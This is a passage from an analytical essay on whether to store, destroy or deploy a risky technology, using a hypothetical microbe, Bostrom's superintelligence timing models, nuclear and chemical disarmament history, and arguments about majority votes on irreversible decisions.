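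The long reflection has a similar problem on a larger scale. Somebody would have to protect the world from war, catastrophe and premature decisions for centuries. People would need to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values, which MacAskill calls the lock-in paradox. Hanson replies that a central power strong enough to limit competition and promote deliberation is itself a likely cause of lock-in, and that MacAskill does not consider this risk from the rules he favours. *Viatopia* calls for both a wide range of possible futures and enough stability that the structures protecting them can't easily be overturned, but leaves open how to reconcile the two. Schliesser would look for institutions that prevent empires and keep cultures diverse. That seems the more promising approach for a stored technology as well, because rival custodians have some reason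 to stop each other from misusing it.

Destruction can also settle more than the people who choose it intend. Suppose the consortium burns its microbe and coastal cities then spend twenty years building filters and waste plants. The consortium might still be able to recreate the microbe for 50 million euros, but by then firms, workers and regulations would be organised around the filters. As in Arthur's model, a better technology may not overcome a rival's lead. A ban can have the same effect. If schools stop teaching the subject and officials build careers on enforcing the ban, later people may never seriously ask whether the ban still makes sense. Some people would choose destruction because they want that permanence.

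One precaution against all three kinds of lock-in is a reauthorisation clause, under which a rule expires unless people renew it. *Beyond Existential Risk* recommends such clauses for major treaties, including those on the rights of digital beings and on resources in space, and also suggests an explicitly temporary ban on claiming territory beyond the Earth. A reauthorisation clause suits a permission to use a technology, because a ruler who benefits from the permission then has to win fresh consent, not just block a repeal. It suits a ban less well if a short lapse before renewal would give someone time to do permanent harm. In that case, a compulsory review while the ban stays in force would be safer, although it would give the ban's supporters the advantage of the status quo.

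## Reasons not to keep the option open

Keeping any technology in reserve can look like the cautious choice. Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) turns this kind of caution into a rule for regulators, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. When regulators face an irreversible harm and know little about its size or likelihood, they should accept some burden now to keep the option of preventing it later, for example by delaying a dam or guarding a freezer. Sunstein adds a separate principle for possible catastrophes, which calls for special precautions against the worst case. He argues that people fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, and that facing unknown probabilities is different from facing known ones.

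His warning that every option tends to carry irreversible losses applies to precaution as well. An agency that holds back a new vaccine until it has ten years of safety data may spare some people a permanent side effect, but others will die of the disease in the meantime. The agency could use the same principle to justify waiting if it looked only at the side effect, or releasing the vaccine if it looked only at the disease. It therefore has to count the losses from waiting when it decides whether to keep the option open.

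### Losses that build up during the wait

The loss from waiting can be too large even when waiting would settle the question. When the consortium was 90 per cent sure that its microbe was beneficial, releasing it at once was worth 70, and an immediate, perfect test would have raised that to 90. If each year of delay removes 3 per cent of the remaining benefit, because waste sinks out of the microbe's reach, waiting is better than immediate release only if the test takes no more than eight years.

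Benefits can also disappear all at once. Aird points out that a group that delays can miss a window of opportunity, after which nothing like the original action is possible. If only the present government would license a release, the consortium could keep the microbe frozen and still lose the chance to use it. Aird adds that delay can be better than acting now only if the group expects to know more later or expects the action to become more beneficial. The consortium might therefore gain from waiting even if it does no research. For example, if cities are already replacing their plastic pipes with metal ones, a release in ten years will do less damage than one today.

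In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom applies this reasoning to AI that could cure all diseases and reverse ageing but might also kill everyone. Without such AI, about 170,000 people die every day. He therefore compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is deciding whether to have a dangerous operation. He rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette because anyone who declines to play roulette is safe.

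In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live. After a successful launch, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. A failed launch would kill everyone immediately. If the chance of failure is x, launching now increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below about 97 per cent.

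This startling figure depends on counting a year of life in the distant future as fully as next year. Bostrom's later models often use a discount rate of 3 per cent a year. At that rate, an expected 40 years are worth about 18 years today, and an expected 1,400 are worth only about 33. The same comparison between launching now and never launching then gives a much lower limit:

| Life expectancy after success | Discount rate | Highest acceptable chance that everyone dies |
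|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | none | 97% |
| 1,400 years, each twice as good as now | 3% a year | 72% |
| 1,400 years | 3% a year | 44% |
| 60 years | none | 33% |

Even the lowest of these limits is far above what most people would think tolerable, but a group need not choose between now and never. It can wait while researchers make the system safer. Suppose that people care only about living to see a successful launch, and that 2.5 per cent of them die each year. Another year's wait is worthwhile if

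0.975 × (1 − next year's risk) > 1 − this year's risk

If the risk starts at 50 per cent and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best wait is nine years, by which time the risk is about 19 per cent. If research halves the risk each year, four years are enough to bring it down to 3 per cent. If research removes only a hundredth of the risk each year, the deaths during the delay outweigh the gain in safety, and it is best to launch at once. In his fuller models, Bostrom also finds that both very fast and very slow progress favour an early launch, and that the best delay is usually less than ten years. If the risk is extremely high and research hardly reduces it, in his model it is best never to launch.

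Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest just after a system is finished, when researchers can study it directly. He therefore suggests that, under many assumptions, it is best to build the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment. A finished but undeployed system is in storage, so this is advice to store the technology briefly, test it and then use it. Bostrom also models a series of imperfect safety tests and finds that adjusting the launch date in response to the results, earlier after repeated passes and later after repeated failures, does better than any fixed date.

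The calculations cover only people alive now. When Bostrom introduced *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on a discussion forum, he stressed that he had set aside the analysis that counts possible future people, and that other important factors would also affect the best timing. Counting future people could reverse the conclusion, as he showed in a 2003 paper. If civilisation could last a billion years, a ten-year delay would lose one hundred-millionth of that time. The delay would be well worth it if it reduced the risk of extinction by even one in a million.

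Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, finds the support for faster AI development in Bostrom's paper abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that the race to superintelligence may kill him before he turns 65. He may be objecting partly to the figures people put into such models, because Bostrom's model recommends waiting when the risk is high and falling at a reasonable rate. The comparison to surgery also has a problem, because a patient accepts the danger of an operation for himself, whereas launching superintelligence would impose one date and one risk on everybody. Bostrom accepts that the old, the sick and the poor have more reason to want an early launch than people who are young and comfortable.

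How much people lose by waiting also depends on other developments. Bostrom calculates that if ordinary medicine were about to slow age-related decline by 90 per cent, waiting 50 years would carry less risk of death than waiting 10 years does today. A group deciding how long to store a technology should therefore ask whether anything else could provide part of the same benefit in the meantime.

Losses from delay are usually a reason not to store a technology only when the alternative is to use it. If the consortium burns its microbe, waste will keep building up at sea just as it would with the microbe in a freezer. The exception is when storage causes other people to wait. Coastal cities might put off building filters because they expect the microbe to remove the waste one day. If that delay loses benefits worth 40, and being able to use the microbe later is worth 30, storage does more harm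 than good. Burning the cultures would at least give the cities a reason to start building. Members of Congress had a similar worry about nuclear waste when they limited support for temporary stores that might delay final burial.

### A decision that comes round every year

Storage postpones the final decision, and everyone who controls the store in the meantime gets a chance to make it. The argument of Schubert and Garfinkel about repeated opportunities therefore applies, provided that the yearly chance of taking the irreversible step never falls below some floor. If the floor is f, the chance of going n years without taking the step is at most

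(1 − f)ⁿ

which gets closer and closer to zero as n grows. With a floor of 1 per cent, the chance that the group has taken the step is at least 63 per cent after a century and 87 per cent after two. A custodian who tells each new government that the risk this year is only 1 per cent may be right every time.

Schubert and Garfinkel thought their argument might explain why so many social movements end up large or partisan. The custodian of a stored technology may eventually release it or destroy it. Suppose that each year, whatever the evidence, there is a 1 per cent chance that somebody orders the microbe's release and a 2 per cent chance that somebody orders its destruction. If the consortium never learns anything, there is a one in three chance that the microbe will eventually be released. Release is worth −110 on average, so indefinite storage is worth about −37, while burning the cultures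 today is worth 0.

If a perfect test is coming, the consortium has to weigh the value of its result against the chance that someone acts first. After ten years, there is a 74 per cent chance that the microbe will still be in the freezer and a 9 per cent chance that somebody will have released it. Storage is then worth about 12, which is much less than 30 but better than destruction. If the test took 20 years, storage would be worth slightly less than nothing. The repeated-opportunity argument therefore supports limiting how long the microbe is stored, but only weakly supports refusing to store it at all.

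The argument depends on the yearly chance staying above some floor, and it could fail to do so in several ways. The chance may shrink quickly as habits form around storage and the people who wanted to end it retire. If it starts at 1 per cent and falls by a twentieth of its value every year, the chance that anyone ever takes the step is only about 18 per cent, because the yearly chances add up to a limited total however many years pass. A slower decline might not prevent the step. If the chance were one in two in the first year, one in three in the second, one in four in the third and so on, it would approach zero, yet the group would have only a 1 per cent chance of going 99 years without taking the step.

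The group may also be unsure whether the yearly chance of taking the step has a floor above zero. If the yearly chance is equally likely to be 2 per cent or zero, because some powerful member will always refuse, the average is 1 per cent. The chance of taking the step within a century is then about 43 per cent, compared with 63 per cent if the yearly chance were known to be 1 per cent, and it will never exceed 50 per cent over any period. If the century passes without the step, the group should think it about 88 per cent likely that the yearly chance was always zero. The repeated deferrals over smallpox are evidence of this kind, since destruction never seems to have been likely while the two custodians opposed it.

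Finally, the series of opportunities may end, either because the group dissolves or because rebuilding becomes so cheap that the step is no longer irreversible. Schubert and Garfinkel acknowledge this in a footnote, citing John Maynard Keynes's remark that in the long run we are all dead. They advise a movement to work out whether it wants to end up where it seems to be heading and, if not, to look for ways to prevent it.

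### Giving up a choice so that others can rely on it

Most of the calculations about the consortium assume that nobody else reacts to what it keeps in its freezer. In that case, an extra option cannot hurt a group that chooses well, because the group can ignore it. But if other people react to the group having the option, it can hurt the group a great deal.

Giving up an option on purpose, so that others can rely on you not to use it, is called commitment. The American economist Thomas Schelling made it a central idea in the study of conflict. An army that burns the bridge behind it can no longer retreat. An enemy who sees the fire knows the army will have to fight, and may decide to leave it alone.

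Suppose a state holds a powerful system whose storage is worth 30 to it. A neighbour sees what the state does and then decides whether to start a programme of its own, which would cost the state 50. For the neighbour, the programme costs 5, while living next to the stored system without one costs 25 in lost security. If the state destroys its system, the neighbour has nothing to fear and nothing to gain from a programme. The results are:

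| The state's choice | The neighbour builds | The neighbour does not build |
|---|---|---|
| Store | state −20, neighbour −5 | state 30, neighbour −25 |
| Destroy | state −50, neighbour −5 | state 0, neighbour 0 |

If the state stores its system, the neighbour builds, because it gets −5 by building and −25 by not building. If the state destroys the system, the neighbour does not build, because it gets 0 by not building and −5 by building. The state therefore gets −20 from storing the system and 0 from destroying it, so it does better to destroy it, even though the system would have been worth 30 if nobody else had cared. Promising never to use the system would not help, because the neighbour knows that the state could break the promise.

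The neighbour may be less predictable than this. Let s be the chance that it builds if the state stores its system, and d the chance that it builds if the state destroys it. Storage is worth 30 − 50s and destruction is worth −50d, so destruction is better only when

s − d > 0.6

Destruction is therefore the better choice only if it reduces the chance of a rival programme by more than 60 percentage points. If the neighbour would have built anyway, destruction leaves the state with a rival and no reserve of its own. If storage deters the neighbour from competing, s is smaller than d, and destruction both makes a rival programme more likely and gives up the reserve. People who favour commitment and people who favour deterrence often disagree about how the neighbour would respond, and the game provides no way to find out.

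The neighbour also has to be able to see the destruction. A state that could appear to destroy its system while hiding a copy would keep the 30 and avoid the 50, so a neighbour who understands this will not believe an announcement. Destruction is therefore a much weaker commitment for an AI model, whose deletion outsiders cannot check, than for a missile that inspectors can watch engineers cut up. Such a commitment is also of little use to the consortium, because another laboratory that wants to sell a plastic-eating microbe will probably go ahead whether or not the consortium burns its own.

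### Disarmament that is meant to last

Governments have accepted something like the argument for commitment in nuclear disarmament, where they treat irreversibility as an aim. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, which nearly every state has signed, commits its members to work towards nuclear disarmament. As Ritchie recounts, the treaty's 2000 review conference adopted thirteen practical steps, the fifth of which was to apply the principle of irreversibility to nuclear disarmament and related arms control. The 2010 conference reaffirmed the steps.

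The states did not say what the principle required. Britain and Norway later funded research on it, and Wilton Park, a British forum for policy discussions, held yearly meetings from 2022. According to Wilton Park (2024), participants distinguished irreversibility during disarmament from irreversibility once disarmament is complete. They also discussed how irreversibility relates to latency, the ability of a state without nuclear weapons to build them fairly quickly.

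Ritchie describes a scale of irreversibility for nuclear disarmament, based on a 2011 study for the Swiss government that measured irreversibility by the cost and difficulty of rearming. At the lower end, a state dismantles its warheads but keeps everything else, including the components. At the upper end, it also gives up all means of producing nuclear weapons. Ritchie would extend the scale to cover civilian reactors and fuel plants, because a state that has them is better placed to rearm. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty guarantees its members' right to peaceful nuclear energy, so disarmament that went that far would conflict with the treaty.

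He prefers a standard of "adequate" irreversibility to a total one, because nobody can guarantee that a determined state will never rearm. He also distinguishes a state's capacity to rearm from its intention to. His main example is the United States in the 1990s, which had no plan to give up nuclear weapons but began to lose the ability to maintain them. After the Soviet Union collapsed, senior officials lost interest, the armed forces offered no dedicated nuclear career, and experienced designers left the laboratories. Critics complained of "structural disarmament", and the government then acted to stop the decline.

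This example shows that a weapons programme can begin to decline without anyone ordering it, which makes deep disarmament more plausible than people often assume. But the government could reverse the decline because it still had its factories, laboratories and many of its experts. Disarmament would have to go well beyond what happened in the 1990s before another state could rely on it.

Christopher Ford, a former American official who worked on non-proliferation, thinks irreversible disarmament is a misguided aim. In *Critiquing the "Irreversibility" of Nuclear Disarmament* (2024), he calls it a fiction. He argues that people built nuclear weapons from nothing once, and that a second attempt would be far easier because everyone now knows it can succeed. This understates the loss of practical skill, which might force later builders to reinvent a good deal, but Ritchie would accept the basic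 point. The two disagree more about whether making disarmament harder to reverse is good than about whether it can be final.

Ford argues that reversibility has helped states disarm. When the United States dismantled thousands of warheads after the Cold War, it kept others in storage in case relations with Russia got worse. He thinks that without this reserve, the United States would have reduced its deployed weapons more slowly and perhaps stopped sooner. That is plausible, since disarming is less risky for a government that can change its mind. However, the reserve also gave Russia a reason to keep one, so it may have made later reductions harder even if it helped with the early ones.

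He also suspects that America's inability to produce many new warheads has encouraged Russia and China to expand their arsenals. In the game's terms, he believes a state that can rearm is less likely to face a rival programme. He offers no direct evidence of either government's motives, and both could have had other reasons. Still, his suspicion is reason enough for a state not to assume that its restraint will reassure everyone.

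Some supporters of disarmament have wanted every state to be able to reverse it. The American writer Jonathan Schell proposed in 1984 that former nuclear states all keep the ability to rebuild their weapons, so that none would gain by cheating. Ford thinks this would probably not work, and notes that Schelling also criticised it. One difficulty is that in a crisis each state might rush to rebuild for fear that another had already started, and the first to finish could threaten the rest. The danger is greater if states can rebuild quickly.

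Disarmament can be useful as a commitment even if the knowledge and materials to reverse it always remain, provided that rebuilding takes long enough and is visible. If inspectors would detect a new programme within three months and the state would need two years to produce a weapon, other states would have at least 21 months to respond. If the state needed only four months, they might have just one. In the game, suppose that the state could still rebuild slowly after destroying its system, that this ability is worth 10 to it, and that it leaves a 30 per cent chance that the neighbour builds. The state's expected payoff is then 10 − 0.3 × 50 = −5, which is worse than perfect commitment but much better than the −20 from storage.

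The research has not yet led to agreement among governments. Wilton Park's *Irreversibility in nuclear disarmament 2025* (2025) describes a meeting intended to bring irreversibility into the results of the 2026 NPT review conference. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that the conference ended in May without an agreed text, the third in a row to do so, and that the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals had expired in February. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) attributes the deadlock to a dispute over Iran, so the outcome is not evidence that states rejected irreversibility, but it does suggest that they are far from putting it into practice.

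### The destruction of chemical weapons

States have gone much further with chemical weapons. On 7 July 2023 the United States destroyed the last munition in its declared stockpile, at a plant in Kentucky. It was the last state with a declared stockpile to finish, and the OPCW (2023), the international body that oversees the ban, confirmed that all declared stocks had been irreversibly destroyed. An editorial by VOA, the American government's broadcaster, said the work took the United States more than 30 years. It also quoted a statement that this was the first time an international body had verified the destruction of an entire category of declared weapons of mass destruction.

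The word "declared" matters here, as it did for smallpox, because inspectors can watch a state burn the shells it has listed but not those it has hidden. The destruction was also irreversible only for the munitions, since chemists still know how to make nerve agents and mustard gas, and many countries have a chemical industry that could supply equipment and ingredients. A government would probably find it much easier to rebuild a chemical arsenal than a nuclear one.

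The commitment therefore depends on continued inspection and on what people think of the weapons. The OPCW (2023) said it would keep monitoring and that dealing with the use and threatened use of toxic chemicals as weapons would remain a priority. Ritchie regards social stigma as the most advanced form of irreversibility based on ideas. He finds it hard to imagine what would have to change before a country like Britain accepted chemical warfare again. Stigma may well restrain such a country more effectively than losing some shells, but the OPCW's priorities show that it does not restrain everyone.

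This success does not show that states will give up whatever they agree to ban. VOA called the American stockpile obsolete, and a government gives up little by destroying weapons it no longer wants. In the game, storing such weapons might be worth 2 instead of 30, and destroying them would then be the better choice if it reduced the chance of a rival programme by more than 4 percentage points. States will probably find it much harder to commit to destroying a weapon they still think could save them.

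Ford points out that the lasting cases of nuclear disarmament followed large political changes. Argentina and Brazil replaced their military governments before they built trust over their nuclear programmes. South Africa dismantled a small arsenal as apartheid was ending and the threat it had perceived from communist forces was disappearing. These changes made the countries want nuclear weapons less, which no treaty can do just by making the weapons harder to rebuild.

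Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in return for assurances about its security and borders. Ford notes that it could not have maintained or effectively used them, so it may have given up less than people now suppose. But Ukraine could not get the warheads back, whereas Russia could later break its assurances, and did so when it invaded. A state that destroys a system in return for another's restraint should therefore ask for something equally hard to take back, or give up its own system in stages while the other side does the same.

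## Whether a majority may decide irreversibly

The members of a consortium or a state seldom all agree about giving something up for good, so they usually vote. Suppose the consortium has 100 members, and 51 vote to incinerate every culture of the microbe while 49 vote to keep them in the freezer. Hardly anyone would doubt that the 49 should accept the result of a vote on next year's budget, but it is less obvious that they should accept the burning of the last culture. West Germans argued about the same problem in the early 1980s, over nuclear power stations and new missiles.

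### The chance to win next time

The German social scientists Guggenberger and Offe (1983) asked in *Politik aus der Basis* what allows a majority to decide for everyone. Citizens of a modern state hold convictions they will never reconcile, yet the state has to act. Majority voting lets it act without settling who is right, because its decisions are "always provisional and revisable".

Other writers explain why this matters to the losers. Bangert (2020), in *Democratic majority principle in trouble?*, draws on the philosopher John Rawls: people who lose accept the majority's laws because they may later form a majority of their own. The German book *Das Mehrheitsprinzip in der Demokratie* makes this a condition, holding that a majority can bind the minority only if the minority can expect to govern one day. The lawyers Hofmann and Dreier (1989), in *Repräsentation, Mehrheitsprinzip und Minderheitenschutz*,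 add that regular elections make political rule itself reversible by limiting it in time. The argument against irreversible majority decisions then has three steps:

1. People who lose a vote have reason to accept the result because they may win later and reverse it.
2. An irreversible decision takes that chance away.
3. A bare majority that decides irreversibly therefore lacks its usual claim to bind the losers.

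Guggenberger and Offe put the conclusion more bluntly, writing that nobody may "change the world" with 51 per cent of the votes. They were thinking of residents around Wyhl, where the government planned a nuclear power station, and of people who feared a nuclear attack more because the warning time had fallen from about fifteen minutes to six. The Wyhl residents feared that they and their descendants would end up living in a second Ruhr, Germany's old industrial heartland. Guggenberger and Offe argue that a majority endangers the peace the constitution is meant to keep if it irreversibly damages the basis of a minority's normal life.

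They did not want to abolish majority rule. The journalist Theo Sommer had warned that anyone who dissolves the majority principle dissolves democracy. They agreed, but replied that those who overstretched the principle were the ones dissolving it. They developed the subject in a collection of essays they edited, *An den Grenzen der Mehrheitsdemokratie* (1984).

The argument combines a claim about what an outvoted minority will do with a claim about what it ought to do. Vobruba (2006), in *The Limits of Legitimation*, makes only the first. He suggests that the more clearly a minority can expect to reverse a decision, the more likely it is to accept it. That is plausible, but acceptance is poor evidence that a decision was fair. Vobruba notes, following the sociologist Georg Simmel, that a minority may give in only because resistance would be useless. A minority may also refuse to accept a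 fair decision. So even if irreversible decisions cause more unrest, this does not by itself show that the majority had no right to make them.

### How much the losers have at stake

We can calculate when the loss of a second chance should matter. Suppose the 49 members could leave the consortium before the burning and take a culture with them. They would get their way on the microbe but lose their say in nine other matters, each worth 10 to them. If they stay, they expect to win 40 per cent of the votes on any matter that remains open, so the nine matters are worth 0.4 × 90 = 36 to them.

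Suppose the microbe is worth m to them. Staying is then worth 36 + 0.4m if a later vote could reverse today's decision, but only 36 if the decision is final. Leaving is worth m either way.

| Worth of the microbe to the losers | Staying, if the decision is reversible | Staying, if it is final | Leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 36 | 10 |
| 50 | 56 | 36 | 50 |
| 70 | 64 | 36 | 70 |

Irreversibility changes what the losers should do only when the microbe is worth between 36 and 60. Below 36, they should stay even if the decision is final, because they can still win on other matters. Above 60, they should leave even if the decision is reversible.

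The argument about second chances therefore applies to fewer decisions than it first appears to. A town council that fells an old tree by one vote cannot undo the decision, but the people who wanted to keep the tree can still hope to win the next vote about the park. A parliament that bans a religion could repeal the ban after the next election, but believers would still have good reason to reject it in the meantime.

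Guggenberger and Offe's own condition fits these results better than the three-step argument does. They say that a vote must never take from the losers something that matters more to them than the peace that comes from everyone accepting majority rule. Irreversibility makes such a loss more likely, but the size of the loss also matters. The loss of mere privileges does not count under their condition, so a company could not object that a vote would permanently end its monopoly.

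### Repealing a decision and undoing its effects

"Reversible" can refer to a decision or to its consequences. Andrae (2017), in *Rationalität, Demokratie und Reversibilität*, calls a decision revisable if people can change the rule they made, and reversible if they can undo its consequences. A new majority in the consortium could repeal the resolution to burn the cultures, but that would not bring the cultures back. Conversely, if the consortium's charter forbids release forever, the cultures may survive while no majority is allowed to use them.

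Andrae quotes the political scientist Adam Przeworski, who wrote that in a democracy "nothing is decided definitively". Andrae points out that the claim is meaningful only if people can both change a rule and undo its effects. No real democracy meets that standard. Nuclear waste will need careful storage for thousands of years after a country gives up nuclear power, and nobody can bring back people killed in a war.

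Andrae thinks decisions that can be reversed, but only at great expense, are more common. His examples include currency reforms and the change from a planned economy to a market one. He counts the cost as prohibitive only when a whole society would prefer the alternative but is deterred by the cost. Demolishing the Palace of the Republic in Berlin cost more than 100 million euros, but by that test the expense does not show that building it was irreversible.

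Many ordinary decisions are partly irreversible. Money spent on a road is gone, and children cannot get back four years lost to bad schooling. A parliament that refused to do anything irreversible by simple majority could hardly govern. If the losers have a 40 per cent chance of winning the next vote, and a 25 per cent chance that undoing the decision will then still be worth the cost, their chance of reversing it is 10 per cent rather than 40. As that chance falls, the majority's claim to bind them should weaken gradually, so the argument provides no threshold at which a simple majority stops being enough.

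The premise that losers may win next time also has exceptions. Some minorities lose every time because few people share their language or religion. Being able to repeal a law helps them little if they will never have the votes to do it. Hofmann and Dreier mention countries that abandoned first-past-the-post elections, in which the candidate with the most votes takes the seat, because the same party would otherwise have stayed in power. Vobruba adds that majority decisions are harder to accept when a minority's interests are concentrated in one region, as they were at Wyhl. In such cases, the losers need protection even from decisions that a later parliament could reverse.

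### When refusing to decide is also final

Sunstein's warning that every option tends to carry irreversible losses also applies to votes. If the consortium keeps its microbe frozen until the waste has sunk out of reach, the members who wanted to release it will have lost permanently without anyone voting against them.

Both sides can therefore often use the three-step argument. People near a planned reactor can say that a 51 per cent majority has no right to impose the reactor's waste on them for ever, and people who need its electricity can say the same about being deprived of it for ever. If the argument ruled out every irreversible result that lacked broad support, it would sometimes rule out both building and not building.

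Guggenberger and Offe seem to avoid this problem by protecting what is normal for the minority. They ask officials to imagine being told to leave a house they have lived in for twenty years, or seeing a huge project threaten their village. That is a fair request, but it favours people who already have something to defend. A family that has never had a decent home also has something basic at stake, and protecting what is normal for them does not help them. In the consortium's case, fishermen on a coast full of plastic might likewise object that waiting prolongs the conditions they want changed.

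Andrae argues that a reversible choice is better for society in the long run, because people who avoid nuclear power can still adopt it later, whereas people who adopt it can never be free of its waste. This comparison of future choices leaves out what people lose by waiting. He accepts that nuclear power may bring a larger benefit in the short run, for example through cheaper electricity. That benefit might be large enough to justify the lasting burden, so comparing future choices is not enough to decide whether to adopt nuclear power.

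### What May's theorem supports

The best-known mathematical argument for simple majority rule does not depend on anyone's chance of winning later. In 1952 the American mathematician Kenneth May considered a group choosing between two options, with three conditions on how it counts the votes:

- Members count equally, so the result stays the same if two members exchange votes.
- The options count equally, so if every member switched sides, the result would switch too.
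- Extra support helps, so if an option is tied or winning and a member moves towards it, that option wins.

May proved that simple majority rule is the only rule that meets all three conditions. If members count equally, only the number of votes on each side matters. Suppose the consortium splits 50 to 50 between storing and destroying. If everyone switched sides, the totals would not change, so neither could the result. But because the options count equally, the result would also have to reverse. Only a tie satisfies both requirements. If one member then changes sides and makes it 51 to 49, the third condition makes the larger side win, and it still wins if more members join it. The same reasoning works when some members abstain.

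A rule that requires two thirds of the votes to destroy the microbe breaks only the condition that options count equally. It still treats voters equally in the sense that each member has one vote of the same weight. But it gives more influence to whichever members prefer storage, since 34 of them can defeat the other 66.

The theorem does not show that the options should count equally. The consortium can vote again only if it chooses storage, so Schubert and Garfinkel's argument about repeated opportunities works against storage. If each yearly vote were a coin toss, the microbe would have about a one in a thousand chance of surviving ten votes. For storage and destruction to be equally likely over the ten years, each vote would need about a 7 per cent chance of ending in destruction.

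This bias is smaller when members rarely change their minds. If nobody ever did, the first vote would settle the matter whichever side won it. The bias is largest when opinion swings back and forth, so a higher threshold for destruction makes the most sense then.

Treating destruction differently from storage makes less sense when storage is nearly as final. If the stored microbe escaped, the escape could be impossible to reverse, and the members who voted to burn the cultures would then have lost for good. The distinction also makes less sense when the consortium could rebuild the microbe cheaply. The difference in treatment should therefore depend on how much harder one option is to reverse than the other. How large a majority to require is a separate problem, for which economists have built models.

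Any such threshold lets a minority block what the majority wants. The 34 members who block destruction cannot order a release, so they have less power than a ruling majority. But if they block destruction year after year, the result is the same as if they had chosen permanent storage. Similarly, two custodians and their supporters secured repeated deferrals at the World Health Assembly. If an escape happens while the minority is still blocking destruction, the majority also suffers an irreversible loss.

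May's theorem also covers only choices between two options, and the consortium has three. Suppose a third of its members most want to use the microbe, would store it as their second choice, and least want to destroy it. Another third would rather store it than destroy it, and fear its use most. The last third most want to destroy it, but think storage so risky and expensive that they would rather use the microbe than store it. Two thirds then prefer using it to storing it, two thirds prefer storing it to destroying it, and two thirds prefer destroying it to using it.

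If every option were reversible, the majority could keep changing its decision forever. Here the cycle stops as soon as members choose an option the consortium can't undo. If the cultures are in the freezer and the chairman asks only whether to release them, a two-thirds majority will vote in favour, and no later vote can reverse the release. If the chairman first asks members to choose between releasing and destroying the cultures, they will choose destroying. In a second vote they will choose storing over destroying, so the cultures will stay in the freezer. A two-thirds rule doesn't protect against this, because each of these majorities is large enough to meet it.

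### Who fixes the status quo

A supermajority rule protects whatever happens if neither side gets enough votes, so the people who choose that default may decide the outcome. Suppose 60 members want to store the microbe and 40 want to destroy it. If storage continues unless two thirds vote to end it, the microbe survives easily. If the charter requires destruction unless two thirds vote to renew storage, the microbe is destroyed, even though every member votes for the same side as before.

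Defining the status quo as whatever the consortium is doing now may not settle this, because people can change that just before a vote. A director who quietly begins dismantling the freezer could claim that destruction is already under way and that the other side needs two thirds to stop it. In other cases there is no obvious starting point. When a reactor's licence is about to expire, its owner may describe operation as the status quo, while its opponents may say that the law already provides for closure.

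Reversibility is a better basis than habit for choosing the default. The default should usually be the option that is easier to reverse, which is generally storage, unless the group is likely to neglect the freezer where the material is kept.

Somebody also has to decide on the two-thirds rule itself. In *Herausforderungen der Demokratie*, a review of Offe's essay collection of the same title, Chaloupek (2004) reports Offe's view that majorities can decide legitimately only within a secure framework that those same majorities cannot decide about. If a simple majority can change the consortium's charter, 51 members can abolish the two-thirds rule and vote to burn the cultures on the same day. Changing the rule must therefore also require a two-thirds majority.

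The usual solution is to agree on such rules early. Guggenberger and Offe recall that for the seventeenth-century English philosopher John Locke, a political community begins when all its members agree to form it and to let the majority decide from then on. Locke thought that requiring unanimity on every later question would make common action impossible. The founders of the consortium could unanimously agree to majority decisions on ordinary matters and a higher threshold for irreversible ones. They would find this easier before anyone has bred a microbe, since few of them would know which side they would be on.

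But a rule that protects itself is hard to change, and later members never agreed to it. North Carolina's 1776 constitution ordered that its declaration of rights never be violated, and Andrae counts such clauses among the ways one generation restricts the next. This is MacAskill's lock-in paradox on a small scale. Such a rule may be acceptable if it only slows a decision down, but it is harder to defend if it lets a small minority block any decision forever.

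Chaloupek reports that Offe considered two other reactions to the difficulties of majority rule, which were to leave the subject alone or to expect no more from democracy than party competition and a peaceful change of power. Offe preferred to modify majority rule, for example by using federal procedures, moving decisions to a different level of government, or giving proportional representation more weight. Some of these changes may suit decisions about a technology better than a higher voting threshold would. If the people around Wyhl would bear most of the risk, requiring their region's consent would protect them more precisely than requiring a two-thirds vote of the whole country. But it would also let one region refuse something that everyone else needed, and the waste would outlast any region's present voters.

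### People who have no vote

The three-step argument concerns people who lose a vote but can vote again. Most of the people an irreversible decision affects may not have been born yet. They can't vote on the decision before it is made or reverse it later, whatever majority of living voters is required.

Bangert recounts that in 1979 the philosopher Hans Jonas doubted whether democratic majorities would make the sacrifices needed to protect later generations from a threatening future. Guggenberger and Offe had nearly the opposite worry, that a majority would push through irreversible projects against a minority's will. A supermajority rule may help protect the minority, but it may also make the sacrifices Jonas had in mind harder to pass. If burning the cultures is the sacrifice that would protect later generations, 34 members can block it under a two-thirds rule.

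Jonas considered whether a well-meaning and well-informed tyranny might do better. He thought Marxism was the most promising form, but concluded that it failed because of its utopian elements. Bangert rejects this kind of solution because knowing the right aim does not tell a ruler how to achieve it. Nearly everyone accepts that people owe something to later generations, but economists disagree about what. Some say it is enough to pass on the same total wealth, since factories or knowledge can make up for lost nature. Others say that certain parts of nature have no substitute. A tyrant advised by the first group might release the microbe and compensate later people with new equipment, while one advised by the second might never risk the sea. In either case, nobody could vote the tyrant out after a mistake.

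Andrae proposes imagining a vote by everyone now living and everyone in later generations. This is a useful reminder of who is missing, but it seldom gives a result, because the outcome can depend more on a guess about people nobody can ask than on a clear majority among the living. Suppose 60 of the 100 living members want to burn the microbe, and add nine later generations of 100 people each. If later people are evenly divided, the total is 510 to 490 in favour of burning. If only 45 per cent of them want to burn it, the total is 465 to 535 against.

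The imagined vote might not favor storage, because some later people might prefer that their ancestors had burned the cultures. Storage would let them decide for themselves, but they would also have to pay the guards and live with the risk of an escape, without having chosen either.

We also can't assume that today's minority speaks for later generations. The 49 members who want to keep the microbe may include people who care about those generations, but also people whose jobs depend on the freezer. Andrae notes that in an ageing society the old may outvote the young, who will live longest with the result. That is a reason to listen to younger voters on irreversible questions, but nuclear waste stays dangerous for far longer than they will live. According to Andrae, Offe also doubted that people's concern for later generations extends very far, since we can hope to meet our great-grandchildren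 at most.

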